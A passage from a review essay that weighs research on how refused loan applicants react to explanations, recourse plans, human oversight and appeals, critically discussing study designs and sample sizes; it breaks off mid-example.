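Surveys provide a different kind of support for the view. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, surveyed 62 members of the public and 37 bank employees. All but one of the members of the public who answered thought that customers are entitled to an explanation when a bank refuses them a loan, and about two thirds considered a legal right to an explanation very important. Among the bank employees, 86.5% supported a mandatory right, and just over half thought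 it should override a bank's need to protect its trade secrets.

These figures are weak evidence of how common these opinions are in Britain. Lui and colleagues recruited members of the public through email and social media, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. They justify their total of 99 participants by citing a minimum of 100 recommended in a textbook on factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of related questions. That minimum is irrelevant to whether 62 volunteers represent a country. The public and the bank employees also answered different questionnaires, so combining the two groups does not make either sample larger. Still, the result is so lopsided that the wish for an explanation is probably common.

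People may want an explanation even if it doesn't change how they judge the decision. When Lui and colleagues asked the public what an explanation should include, 83% wanted a full list of the criteria the bank had used, which was the most popular answer. Such a list closely resembles the list of factors in the 2022 experiment, which did not significantly raise either informational fairness or trustworthiness. Almost as many people, 82%, wanted a list of the bank's concerns about the application, which would be more specific to the case.

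The survey also asked respondents about a principle, without first having them read a refusal. They may want reasons for more than feeling better about a decision. Lui and colleagues argue that a right to explanation would help applicants discover bias or inaccurate data and challenge the decision. An applicant who finds a mistake this way will probably think the refusal less fair than before. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, which restricted solely automated decisions, with a more permissive framework.

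### Results from other settings

If giving reasons generally makes adverse decisions seem fairer, the effect should appear outside home lending. Naomi Aoki and three colleagues at the University of Tokyo (2024) tested this in two experiments whose plans they had registered in advance. The participants were 1,200 senior officers of Japanese stock companies. In the first experiment, they imagined that a ministry's algorithm had rejected their company's application for a grant. In the second, they imagined that a tax authority's algorithm had selected their company for an on-site inspection.

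The researchers told one group of participants that the authority gave no explanation. Four other groups each read about one type of explanation on offer: feature importance, similar past cases, a counterfactual, or a group-based explanation, which shows how outcomes varied across groups in the data used to build the system.

In the University of Tokyo's *Explainable AI for Government*, some types of explanation improved ratings of fairness, accuracy and trustworthiness, but none improved perceived fairness in the tax experiment, and the detailed results differed between the two experiments. The paper suggests that people may look for different kinds of explanation after a grant rejection than after being selected for a tax inspection. A grant rejection resembles a loan refusal, since the company has asked for something and wants to know why it fell short. A company picked for a tax inspection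 may mainly want to know why the authority chose it and not its competitors. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, likewise concludes that the perceived fairness of automated decisions depends on the domain, the task and the stakes.

The Tokyo experiments are a limited test of this view because participants read only a generic description of the type of explanation, not actual reasons. Any rise in ratings was therefore a response to the prospect of an explanation. The same may be partly true in loan studies, where participants gave higher ratings after reading a ranking that had nothing to do with the individual applicant. Good, specific reasons might still have raised fairness ratings in the tax experiment, where the generic description had no effect on them.

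A loan simulation seems to offer much stronger support. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports average trust of 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a feature-importance explanation, 3.87 with a more detailed one and 4.22 with an interactive one that participants could query. The 1.24-point difference between no explanation and the interactive one is more than twice the gain in trustworthiness that Schoeffer and colleagues found.

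However, the simulation had only 15 participants, each assigned to one of the four conditions, which leaves about four people per group. Detecting medium-sized effects across four separate groups normally requires well over a hundred people, though Sunny considers 15 enough. With four per group, the 0.35-point advantage of interactive over detailed explanations is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.4, so the ranking of those two could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives the number of loan scenarios as five in one place and 15 per system in another. Finally, the participants were playing operators who reviewed loan applications with an AI's advice, and had not been turned down themselves.

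*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) provides a more reliable estimate for AI users in general. It pooled data from 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust in it. This is consistent with the modest rise in trustworthiness in the 2022 loan experiment, though the analysis does not isolate people who have received a refusal.

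### Trust in a bad model

The view is most attractive if people who receive more information trust good systems more and bad systems less. The 2022 experiment could not test this because all participants judged the same model. Schoeffer and colleagues wrote that explaining an untrustworthy system more fully should ideally raise informational fairness but lower trust. They warned that designers would have a serious problem if trust rose regardless of how good the system was.

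In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), about 80 participants judged a model after seeing one of three amounts of information. The average trust score was 25.3 among those who saw the most and 16.8 among those who saw the least. The groups' ratings of the model's racial fairness differed, but their ratings of its gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Sunny's participants, too, were more accepting of the less accurate of two AI systems when they could follow its reasoning or question it. So a lender cannot take a rise in trust as a sign that its explanation has helped applicants judge the model correctly.

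### How much reasons add, and to what

Among the outcomes in these studies, informational fairness rises most dependably when people get more information. The gain of 0.97 points in the 2022 experiment probably overstates the effect of better reasons, because the control group had no explanation to rate and did not know that a machine had made the decision. The group that saw only a list of factors is a better control because it avoids both problems. Compared with that group, the fullest notice raised informational fairness by about 0.9 standard deviations and trustworthiness by about 0.5. Average trustworthiness rose from just above neutral to halfway between neutral and agreement. The only evidence in the Schoeffer studies on procedural fairness, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a fair decision, is the pilot's fragile result.

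Neither control group received what American lenders must already provide, which is the specific principal reasons for a refusal. To decide whether a fuller notice is worthwhile, a lender would need to know how much a ranking or a counterfactual adds to a notice that gives up to four reasons specific to the applicant. None of the Schoeffer studies included a group that read such a notice.

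## The view that people want a way to get approved

A notice can state a lender's principal reasons accurately and still leave an applicant with no idea what to do next. Many recourse researchers consider this the more serious gap. They think a refused applicant needs a next step more than an account of the model, and they therefore expect her to respond best to an explanation she can act on. Langer and Valera argue that applicants and loan officers have different needs, and that after a refusal an applicant may mainly want to know how to get a different answer. They also expect good guidance to make the refusal seem fairer, since justice research links informational fairness to explanations that are accurate, timely and insightful.

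Early advocates of counterfactual explanations hoped that a single statement could explain a refusal, give people grounds to contest it and show them what to change. In *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022), Sullivan and Verreault-Julien point out that a counterfactual may serve one of these purposes without serving the others. It can explain a decision and give grounds to object to it without offering anything the person could change, as with the student refused a visa. They therefore treat recourse as a recommendation, with ethical standards of its own. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), they base those standards on the capability approach, an ethical theory about the real options people have. By this standard, a plan helps an applicant only if she could carry it out, and she should have several plans to choose from, because people differ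 in how much time and money they can spare.

### Advice compared with reasons

Langer and Valera made three main predictions about their five rejection letters. They expected participants to prefer any explanation over none, and advice over a letter that only named a factor. They also expected them to prefer advice to borrow less over advice to earn more, because most people would find it easier to follow. The averages below come from their statistical models and are on scales from 1 to 5.

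| Measure | No reason | Factor named | Advice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Informational fairness | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Procedural fairness | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

The first two predictions held on every measure, but the gap between no reason and a named factor was much larger than that between a named factor and advice. For the fairness of the decision, the first gap was 0.89 points and the second 0.32. Showing every participant all five letters probably widened the first gap. Advice made the least difference to procedural fairness, adding only 0.10 points, which was no longer significant once Langer and Valera accounted for whether participants had ever applied for a loan. Even with advice, ratings were only slightly above the midpoint of 3.

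The third prediction failed. Participants did find the advice to borrow less more actionable, by 0.39 points, but they rated it no better for informational or procedural fairness. They rated the decision 0.16 points fairer, which was not a significant difference, and the bank 0.20 points less attractive. Langer and Valera suggest that participants imagined having a reason for asking for that amount. Someone buying a house needs enough to pay for it, so advice to borrow 10% less doesn't get her the loan she wanted. A change can therefore be easy to make and still unwelcome. Langer and Valera still think that more actionable advice can improve reactions, and propose testing features that applicants would mind changing less, such as the repayment period.

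Langer and Valera's advice letters also promised less than a recourse plan does, offering only "a higher chance of approval". They warn that an applicant who follows such advice and is rejected again may react especially badly. Their experiment took about ten minutes, so it could not measure reactions to a second rejection.

### What rejected job applicants ask for

People who have actually been rejected may want something different from people imagining a rejection. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (Olckers, Vidler and Walsh, 2022) surveyed people who had applied for work in the previous year through FlexCareers, an Australian job platform. Only 29% said an employer had explained why their application was unsuccessful.

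The researchers first asked people what an explanation should contain and let them answer in their own words. Of the 130 who answered, 53% wanted to know why they had been unsuccessful and 27% wanted to know how to improve. Thirteen asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". When the researchers later asked respondents to pick one of seven kinds of content, 39% chose how their profile would need to change, 26% the main factors the employer had used to distinguish between applicants, and 24% the characteristics of the successful applicants.

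In the open answers, more people asked why they were rejected than how to get approved, which seems to contradict the view that people want a next step above all. The choices from the list seem to support that view, but the open answers are better evidence of what people had in mind because the list left out their most common request, a personal reason for the rejection. The closest option, the main factors, concerned all applicants. Someone who wanted to know why she in particular was rejected might have picked the option about changing her profile because it at least concerned her own application.

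Hiring also differs from lending because a rejected candidate usually cannot get the same job by improving, since somebody else has it. She can still use the advice elsewhere. A loan applicant can reduce her debt and return to the same lender, so a plan that fits one lender's model is more useful to her. The survey may therefore understate how much loan applicants want such a plan.

Respondents also didn't value explanations only for what they could do with them. When asked how much they would pay for their ideal explanation of a past rejection, 44% said they would pay nothing, and only a quarter would pay more than 20 Australian dollars. Their comments suggest that many resented the question because they thought employers owed them an explanation in return for the work of applying. Some may also have been short of money, since 40% were unemployed. The sample is a weak guide to job seekers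 in general. Only 141 of the nearly 13,000 people FlexCareers emailed completed the unpaid survey, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented.

### Letting applicants shape the plan

Borrowing less may be easy for one applicant but not for another, so a lender could ask each of them what they can change before it recommends anything. Researchers have built tools that accept two kinds of answer. An action constraint limits which changes the algorithm may suggest, for example if an applicant says her income cannot rise by more than 5,000. A priority constraint specifies how hard one change is compared with another.

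Limits and priorities affect the recommendation differently. The applicant has an income of 30,000 and a debt of 2,000, and the algorithm recommends the plan with the smallest total change, measured in typical spreads of 10,000 for income and 1,000 for debt. It recommended raising her income to 40,000, a change of 1, over clearing her debt, a change of 2. If she limits the raise to 5,000, the smallest remaining plan combines an income of 35,000 with a debt of 1,000, a total change of 1.5. If she sets a priority instead, the algorithm multiplies the size of a change by a weight. A weight of 3 on income makes the raise count as 3, so the algorithm recommends clearing the debt. With a weight of 1.5, the raise counts as 1.5, which is still less than 2, so she gets the same plan as before and sees no sign that her answer made any difference.

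*GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a web tool that starts with five plans for getting approved. The applicant can rate how hard each feature is to change, from very easy to impossible, set a range for it and limit how many features a plan may alter. The tool then generates five new plans. It uses a generalised additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features. Because the sum is simple, applicants can also enter hypothetical details and immediately see whether the model would approve them.

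To test the tool, Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through a crowdwork site. Participants chose a profile from 500 applicants rejected by a model trained on data from LendingClub, an American lending website. They then searched until they found at least one plan that would satisfy them as that applicant. The analysis covers the 41 people who correctly answered at least four of eight questions about the tool.

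The plans they chose changed about two features on average. Participants said they chose plans that were within their control, required little or involved an acceptable compromise. Some liked a plan because it would benefit them anyway, for example by lowering their credit utilisation (the share of their available credit in use). Participants rejected plans that seemed unrealistic, required too much or made no sense to them. In their comments, they favoured small changes, a preference that Tominaga and colleagues tested directly with their car-loan plans.

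Participants disagreed sharply about which changes were easy. The loan amount accounted for about a quarter of all the changes in the chosen plans, more than any other feature. Yet six of those plans came from settings that marked it as very easy to change, and nine from settings that marked it as impossible to change. An average rating of advice to borrow less, like the one in Langer and Valera's experiment, can hide this kind of disagreement.

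Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that reflected their stated preferences and eight chose from the default plans. This probably exaggerates the benefit of customisation. A typical participant saw about 15 plans, ten of them customised, and people who stop searching once they are satisfied will tend to choose from the last batch. The study had no control group that received new plans but could not customise them, so nobody can tell how many participants would have been just as happy with a second generic batch. Participants' satisfaction also doesn't show that they chose well. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos question whether counterfactuals are the right basis for recourse in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.

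Participants also wanted to know more about the model than the plans required. Although the task did not call for it, 32 of them tried out hypothetical values for a total of 99 features, only 39 of which appeared in the plan on the screen. Some participants were probably looking for other routes to approval, since they later set preferences for about half of the features they had explored. But the finding fits poorly with the idea that people want a next step instead of an account of the model, because for many of these participants, learning how the model worked was part of finding the next step.

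Seven participants reported puzzling advice. One saw a plan that would have secured approval by requesting $13 more and another that called for requesting $1,613 less. Another participant found that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvement. The model could produce such advice because its score did not always rise or fall steadily as a feature increased.

### The work of customising a plan

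Wang and colleagues' participants rated the tool at about 5 out of 7 for ease of use, but that average excludes the nine people who failed the quiz, who may have found it hardest. *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) describes the effort involved in more detail. Thirty participants played refused applicants, also with LendingClub profiles. Each worked under four conditions in random order: no control over the plans, action constraints, priority constraints, and both types of constraint. They handled two profiles under each condition and had up to five attempts to find a useful plan.

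Participants found the plans more actionable and satisfying when they could set either action constraints or priority constraints, but they also reported more mental demand. Priority constraints took more effort and caused more frustration than action constraints, yet participants rated the resulting plans about the same. They found a useful plan in 55 of 60 attempts with action constraints alone, 54 with priority constraints alone and 57 with both. Having both made participants feel more effective, but they did not rate their plans any higher.

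The confusion was mostly about priorities, with 23 of the 30 participants questioning how their weights affected the plans. One had given some features a weight of 10 and was baffled when the system changed them anyway. As the arithmetic above shows, this can happen because a weight adds a penalty for changing a feature, but the algorithm will still select that change if every alternative has a higher penalty. An action constraint is easier to check because a feature the applicant has locked stays the same. When participants had both, they used weights less often and chose smaller ones.

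Even so, 14 participants considered interaction necessary however well a system could tailor its plans. One said he would still wonder whether a suitable plan was the best one available. Others thought they could do without interaction if the system showed them every option. The participants were mostly young men from a single institution, and they had a written guide and a researcher to answer their questions. An applicant at home, worried about money and unsure what credit utilisation means, would probably find the task harder.

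### Several different plans

A lender can spare the applicant this work by offering a few different plans and letting her choose. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested the idea with 750 participants in their IJCAI-ECAI 2026 paper, *Psychological Benefits and Costs of Diversifying Algorithmic Recourse*. NTT (2026), the Japanese telecommunications company where Tominaga and Kurashima work, announced the paper in August. The researchers compared separate groups of participants, varying the number of plans in a set and how much the plans differed.

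In small sets, more varied plans increased psychological benefits such as willingness to act, without adding psychological burdens. In large sets, variety made the mental effort more noticeable. The researchers had feared this because each plan requires a person to imagine her circumstances differently. Three plans that all involve earning more differ only in the amount. If one involves a raise, another a smaller debt and the third a longer wait, she has to think through three versions of her life and compare them. With ten such plans, there are 45 pairs to compare. The findings support offering a short list of distinct options rather than a long list or several versions of the same advice.

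Algorithms can find far more routes to approval than would fit on such a list. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) reports that, for applicants in a German credit dataset, an algorithm kept returning about four plans as the number of candidates it drew rose from 125 to 16,000. The share of distinct strategies that reached the applicant fell from 21.7% to 1.3%. The plans on a short list therefore depend heavily on how the algorithm is programmed to choose them.

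### The burden on the applicant

Critics object that a plan leaves the applicant to fix a decision that may be wrong. Suppose the applicant in the running example paid off her debt of 2,000 last year, but the lender's record still shows it. Her true score is 6, and the lender should have approved her. An algorithm working from the faulty record could still advise her to earn 10,000 more. That advice would be correct about the model, but she might spend years making up for the lender's mistake.

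A lender may also have an interest in which plan an applicant sees. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that the push for feasible, actionable explanations can lead to explanation hacking, which undermines the ethical standing of those explanations. In a hypothetical case, a lender could advise an applicant to save more without mentioning that its model also penalises her postcode. Her savings and her postcode might both have counted against her, but only the postcode penalty would give her a reason to complain.

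*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) takes the objection further. It calls recourse a major advance, but argues that we should first ask how an outcome defined by the system became worth pursuing, and only then how a person can reach it. The advice to borrow less raises a modest version of this problem, because getting the bank's approval and buying the house are different goals.

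Defenders of recourse can reply that a lender can offer a plan alongside reasons and an appeal. They can draw on Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's distinction between explanation and recommendation. The applicant with the faulty record needs to learn that the lender counted a debt against her, so that she can dispute it. Another applicant, whose record is correct, needs to know how much to pay off. A lender often cannot tell which applicant it is writing to, so it should give both kinds of information. Withholding the plan would not relieve the second applicant of any burden, because she would still have to change something and would have to guess what. This is a good argument for adding a plan to a notice, but it does not support sending a plan alone.

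The lender can also take on part of the burden by promising to honour the plan. Wang and colleagues' tool issues a "recourse receipt" that records the date, the applicant's details, the chosen plans and a digital fingerprint of the model. The bank signs it cryptographically, so the applicant can prove to a third party that the bank issued it. Under this scheme, the bank has to approve her if she makes the changes, but the receipt is a technical demonstration and would protect her only if lenders agreed to be bound by it or the law required them to be.

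Without such a commitment, the lender may update its model while she is still saving, and the plan may no longer work. The usual technical remedy is a "robust" plan, designed to survive updates. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) examines the harms of this approach on 36 datasets and finds that promising robustness widens disparities between groups. Weaker robustness requirements leave applicants with more varied options. The paper proposes sharing the burden through model multiplicity, which means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. In principle, a lender with several equally good models could adopt one that still approves the applicants who followed its earlier advice.

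## The view that outcome, prior attitude and a chance to object matter more

Loan applicants usually learn that they have been rejected before they learn why. By the time they read the reasons or the suggested steps for getting approved, they may already think that the decision is wrong, that a computer should not have made it, or that the bank looks down on people like them. On a more sceptical view of explanations, these judgments largely determine how fair applicants find the rejection, and an explanation changes them only slightly. If so, a lender that wanted applicants to see it as fair would gain more from changing the process, for instance by letting them object, than from improving the rejection notice.

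### Winning and losing

People tend to call a decision fair when it favors them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) measured this effect in an experiment with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about an algorithm that would decide whether they qualified as "Masters", a status that gives access to tasks that usually pay more. They predicted their result, entered their worker ID so that the algorithm could supposedly check their record, and were told whether they had passed. They then rated the algorithm's fairness. Afterward, the researchers told them that the results had been assigned at random.

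The 287 participants who failed rated the algorithm's fairness about 1.04 points lower on a seven-point scale than the 292 who passed, a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers also showed some participants error rates that differed sharply between groups, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, while others saw nearly equal rates. The unequal rates lowered fairness ratings by 0.40 points, less than half the effect of failing.

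Even so, the outcome explained only a modest part of the differences in participants' ratings. Participants' expectations and the error rates they were shown explained 5.9% of the variation. Adding whether they passed or failed raised this to 18.2%, an increase of about 12 percentage points.

Some participants read that the organisation published the algorithm's features and accuracy, and some read that staff would consider each case individually. Neither description significantly changed the ratings. This is weak evidence against explanations, because participants learned only that information about the algorithm existed and received no reasons for their own result. The researchers also suspected that some participants did not believe the descriptions.

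Explanations can still be useful when the outcome has a large effect. Once a lender has rejected applicants, it can only influence how they react. Suppose approved applicants would rate a lender's fairness at 5, those rejected without reasons at 3.5, and those rejected with reasons at 4. The outcome would matter more than the explanation, but the explanation would still close a third of the gap. To get real figures, researchers would have to vary both the outcome and the explanation in the same experiment, but most loan studies, including those by Schoeffer's team, show participants only refusals.

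The outcome effect is a bigger problem for lenders that use customer surveys to check their own fairness. Such a lender could raise its score by approving more people, even if its treatment of different groups stayed the same.

### Attitudes formed before the explanation

The Mechanical Turk workers' ratings also varied with the result they expected. Those who expected to fail rated the algorithm about 0.7 points lower than those who expected to pass, and the lowest ratings came from people who expected to fail and did. Some may have expected to fail because they already thought the algorithm was unfair, which could explain why an expected failure did not seem fairer to them than an unexpected one. One woman who had seen the unequal error rates wrote that her age and sex both put her at a disadvantage.

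In *The Impact of Initial Acceptance Attitudes Toward AI Decisions on User Perceptions*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026) simulated a car-loan refusal with 534 participants. They looked at whether people accepted the refusal before seeing a recourse plan, how they judged the plan, and whether they accepted the refusal afterwards. This comes closer to measuring acceptance of the decision than the 2024 car-loan experiment by Tominaga and colleagues, in which 362 people judged whether a plan was a reasonable explanation.

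Participants who rejected the decision at the outset found the plan less reasonable and less actionable, and they ended up with a more negative attitude to the decision. Comparing people who start with different attitudes cannot show that those attitudes caused the later ratings. If they did, a lender could write an excellent plan and still fail to persuade people who had rejected the decision at first.

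Participants formed their first attitude before they saw the plan, so the plan cannot have caused it. But something else could have caused both an early "no" and a low rating for the plan, in which case the first would predict the second without causing it. A participant with a secure job and no debts might reject the decision because she thinks she obviously qualifies, then find advice to earn more unreasonable for the same reason. Another might distrust AI in general, or give everything low ratings.

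Researchers could test for causation by randomly giving some participants a curt refusal and others a courteous one, then showing everyone the same plan. If the curt refusal made people more negative at first and also lowered their ratings of the plan, the first reaction would be a plausible cause of the lower ratings. Even then, the curt refusal might have affected the ratings in another way, such as by making people read the plan less carefully.

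Some participants moved from rejecting the decision to accepting it, so early attitudes do not fix everyone's final judgment. The researchers' qualitative analysis linked this change to plans that participants thought explained the lender's criteria or were realistic to carry out. Supporters of reasons and of recourse expect these benefits, so the experiment also gives their views some support.

It is harder to say how many people a plan would win over, because someone who is nearly undecided may answer "no" at first and "yes" a few minutes later without having learned anything. A control group that answered both questions without seeing a plan would show how often this happens. People who have changed their minds for some other reason may also describe the plan more favorably.

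### Being reduced to a percentage

Some applicants object to the kind of decision a lender has made, and no rewording of the reasons would satisfy them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, heard many such objections when they ran three experiments in Britain on four styles of explanation:

| Style | What it tells the person |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each factor counted for or against them |
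| Sensitivity | How much each factor would have to differ to change the decision |
| Case-based | What happened to a similar person in the past |
| Demographic | How people of the same age, gender, income or occupation fared |

Input influence is a form of feature-importance explanation, and sensitivity is close to a counterfactual. In the first experiment, 19 people talked through 15 fictional cases involving loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, all of which ended badly for the person in them. The paper's title comes from a participant who complained that the system was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the man's ability. Others disliked having no chance to negotiate, or argued that one person's failure does not mean a similar person will fail.

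A fuller explanation may strengthen these objections, because it shows applicants how the lender generalises from other people. Someone who learns that a stranger with similar finances defaulted may understand the refusal better but also resent it more. Participants did not object to every prediction, however. One accepted the refusal of an applicant with existing debts because it was based on his own record. Another approved of a refusal that came with a sensitivity explanation, saying the right thing was to "reject him, but give him alternatives". So even participants who disliked automated decisions welcomed explanations that people could act on.

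The second experiment randomly divided 325 people into five groups. Four groups each saw one style of explanation and the fifth saw none. Everyone judged 12 cases, which excluded the overbooked flights because almost everyone in the first experiment had found those decisions very unfair. The style of explanation made little difference to the ratings, though it did affect whether people thought the system had used appropriate factors. Its effect on how fair they found the process in the loan cases was barely significant (p = 0.046) and, with this many comparisons, could easily be due to chance.

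In the third experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers reject the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style affected ratings of the process and of the factors used, and in the loan cases it also affected whether participants thought the applicant deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations were rated worst, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations.

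Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain an automated decision, since differences between styles appeared mostly when people could compare them. They suggest that participants who repeatedly saw the same style stopped noticing it and focused on the facts about the applicant. Participants may also have had firm opinions about which facts a bank should use, regardless of how it explained using them.

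This conclusion has limits. The tests that Binns and colleagues report for the second experiment have the degrees of freedom of a comparison between four groups, not five, so they compare the explanation styles with one another and do not show whether an explanation is better than none. An applicant also rarely reads a dozen refusals in the same format, so she may pay more attention to her one letter than these participants did. Someone who applies to several lenders is more like the participants in the third experiment, where style did matter.

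Participants' ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome were also more closely tied to how fair they found the process than to how well they understood it. The correlation was 0.69 for fairness and 0.36 for understanding. These correlations do not show which judgment came first.

### Do applicants prefer a human loan officer?

People who dislike being judged by a computer might take a refusal better from a person. In experiments on bank loans, Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, found that customers generally prefer decisions by human loan officers, whom they see as more humane and trustworthy. The preference depends partly on explanation, because people accepted an algorithm more readily when they could understand how it reached its decisions. Friendly interfaces and interactive features also reduced the aversion somewhat.

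Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in the United States in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. They randomly assigned 777 people to one of four scenarios, covering mortgages, medical insurance, hiring and prison sentences, and asked how acceptable human and automated decisions would be. Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four. They valued human judgment and the ability to consider things that are hard to quantify. However, the mortgage scenario concerned a high or low interest rate, so it does not show how people would react to a refusal.

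Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) polled a nationally representative sample of 4,073 American adults. Only 20% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgage applications. Yet among people who thought they had encountered an automated credit decision, 37% felt generally positive about the experience, 34% felt negative and 29% had no opinion. Experience may have reassured some of those who felt positive, but the question did not separate approvals from refusals, so others may have been pleased to get the credit.

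Percentages like these can also make opinion look more divided than it is. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between hiring processes that differed in several respects. Of 1,911 respondents who saw both kinds of process, 77% chose those with human involvement at a higher rate than those run by AI alone. The other 23% may have had the same preference, because each person made only eight choices and chance had a large influence on individual results. In a simulation where everyone had the same preference, individual results had a standard deviation of 0.27, close to the 0.30 in the real data, so most of the apparent disagreement could be noise.

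These findings concern who people would like to make a decision, which is a separate question from how they feel after a rejection. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, compared reactions to favorable and unfavorable decisions in ten studies. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, the settings included loan and membership applications. Participants were randomly told that either an algorithm or an employee had made the decision. They reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person, but the gap was smaller for rejections.

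Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms?*. Customers like to credit good news to their own merits, which is easier when a person has recognised them. After bad news they protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker, and they can blame a machine as readily as a person. This would help explain why Schoeffer's team found no preference for a human decision-maker after a refusal. A lender that hands its refusals to loan officers may therefore please people asked in advance without making the refusals much easier to take.

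### A chance to object

A lender can also leave the first decision to an algorithm and let applicants challenge it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes contestability as backward-looking because it aims to change a decision already made, whereas recourse concerns what the applicant can do next. The two can require different information. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal might benefit from learning that the model was very uncertain about her case, although this would not explain the refusal or tell her what to change.

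Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations, human oversight and the chance to object in one preregistered loan experiment. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. The researchers randomly varied four things:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None, or the weight of each factor plus counterfactuals |
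| Human oversight | None, or an employee checks decisions about which the system is unsure |
| Contestability | No appeal, an appeal with new information to the original decision-maker, or a fresh decision by another person |
| Stakes | A loan for a home, or for a holiday |

This makes 24 combinations with only about 11 people in each. However, the researchers could estimate the effect of explanations by comparing everyone who got one with everyone who did not, with about 133 people in each group. Participants without an explanation still saw the ten pieces of information that the bank had requested, so the comparison shows the effect of adding reasons to a list of factors.

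Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations raised informational fairness and the chance to object raised procedural fairness. Explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in informational fairness that the other factors left unexplained, and the chance to object accounted for 14% of the corresponding variation in procedural fairness. Both effects are substantial, and the study found no sign that the stakes changed either one.

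The study also found no effect of human oversight on procedural fairness. Because a small sample can miss an effect, the researchers also calculated that the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which statisticians regard as moderate evidence of no effect. Unplanned analyses suggested that oversight slightly worsened ratings of consistency and freedom from bias. Yet in their comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement. The employee in this scenario looked only at uncertain cases, and participants may still have seen the decision as the machine's.

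In a conference poster on a hypothetical bank loan, Xia (2023) reports that 295 participants preferred human involvement before the decision to human involvement on appeal. In Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, however, the appeal improved fairness ratings and the earlier oversight did not. People's choices between two systems may therefore be a poor guide to how fair either one seems by itself. In Xia's second study, with 974 participants, prompting people to think analytically moved their preference towards appeals, which offer applicants a second chance at approval.

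Yurrita and colleagues' results only partly support the sceptical view of explanations. Explanations substantially affected informational fairness. But when the researchers used both kinds of fairness to predict participants' overall fairness ratings, each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. If these links are causal, a lender would raise its overall fairness rating more by improving how fair its process seems by one point than by improving how well it seems to inform people by the same amount. The experiment cannot establish that the links are causal, since these too are only correlations between ratings.

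The design of the questionnaire also explains part of the gain in procedural fairness. One of the seven questions was about whether the decision could be corrected, and participants who had just read about an appeal were bound to score it higher. The chance to object had by far its largest effect on that question.

Ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process were also higher with an appeal, but they stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could submit new information and −0.65 when another person would make a new decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed negative. Many participants wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with someone, which neither appeal allowed.

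Participants read only that Kim could appeal, so they never saw whether the bank took an objection seriously. Yurrita and colleagues also note that Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier tested several designs for appeals and found that none made decisions seem fairer. An applicant who sends proof that she paid off her debt and gets the same refusal may well think the process less fair than if the bank had never invited her to object.

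## The view that acceptance is the wrong goal

Advocates of reasons, recourse and appeals tend to count it as a success when a refused applicant finds the decision fairer. On a fourth view, this is a success only if the decision was sound. A lender might refuse an applicant because its records still show a debt of 2,000 that she paid off last year. If a clear and courteous letter about the debt convinces her that the lender was right, she gives up a loan she qualified for. A letter that made her suspicious would have served her better. People who hold this view want explanations to raise acceptance of sound decisions and lower acceptance of unsound ones.

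In *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) proposed a test based on the idea that perceived fairness should rise if and only if the system is fair. Half the participants would see home-loan refusals from a model trained to approve women and men at equal rates, and the other half would see refusals from a model that decides mostly or entirely by gender. An explanation style would pass if people rated the first model significantly fairer. Researchers would also need to check that participants object to this kind of unfairness, because otherwise a high rating for the second model might mean that people noticed the bias and didn't mind.

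### Acceptance and warranted acceptance

Suppose a lender rejects 100 applicants, 80 for good reason and 20 because of an error. It can send them either a plain letter or a detailed one.

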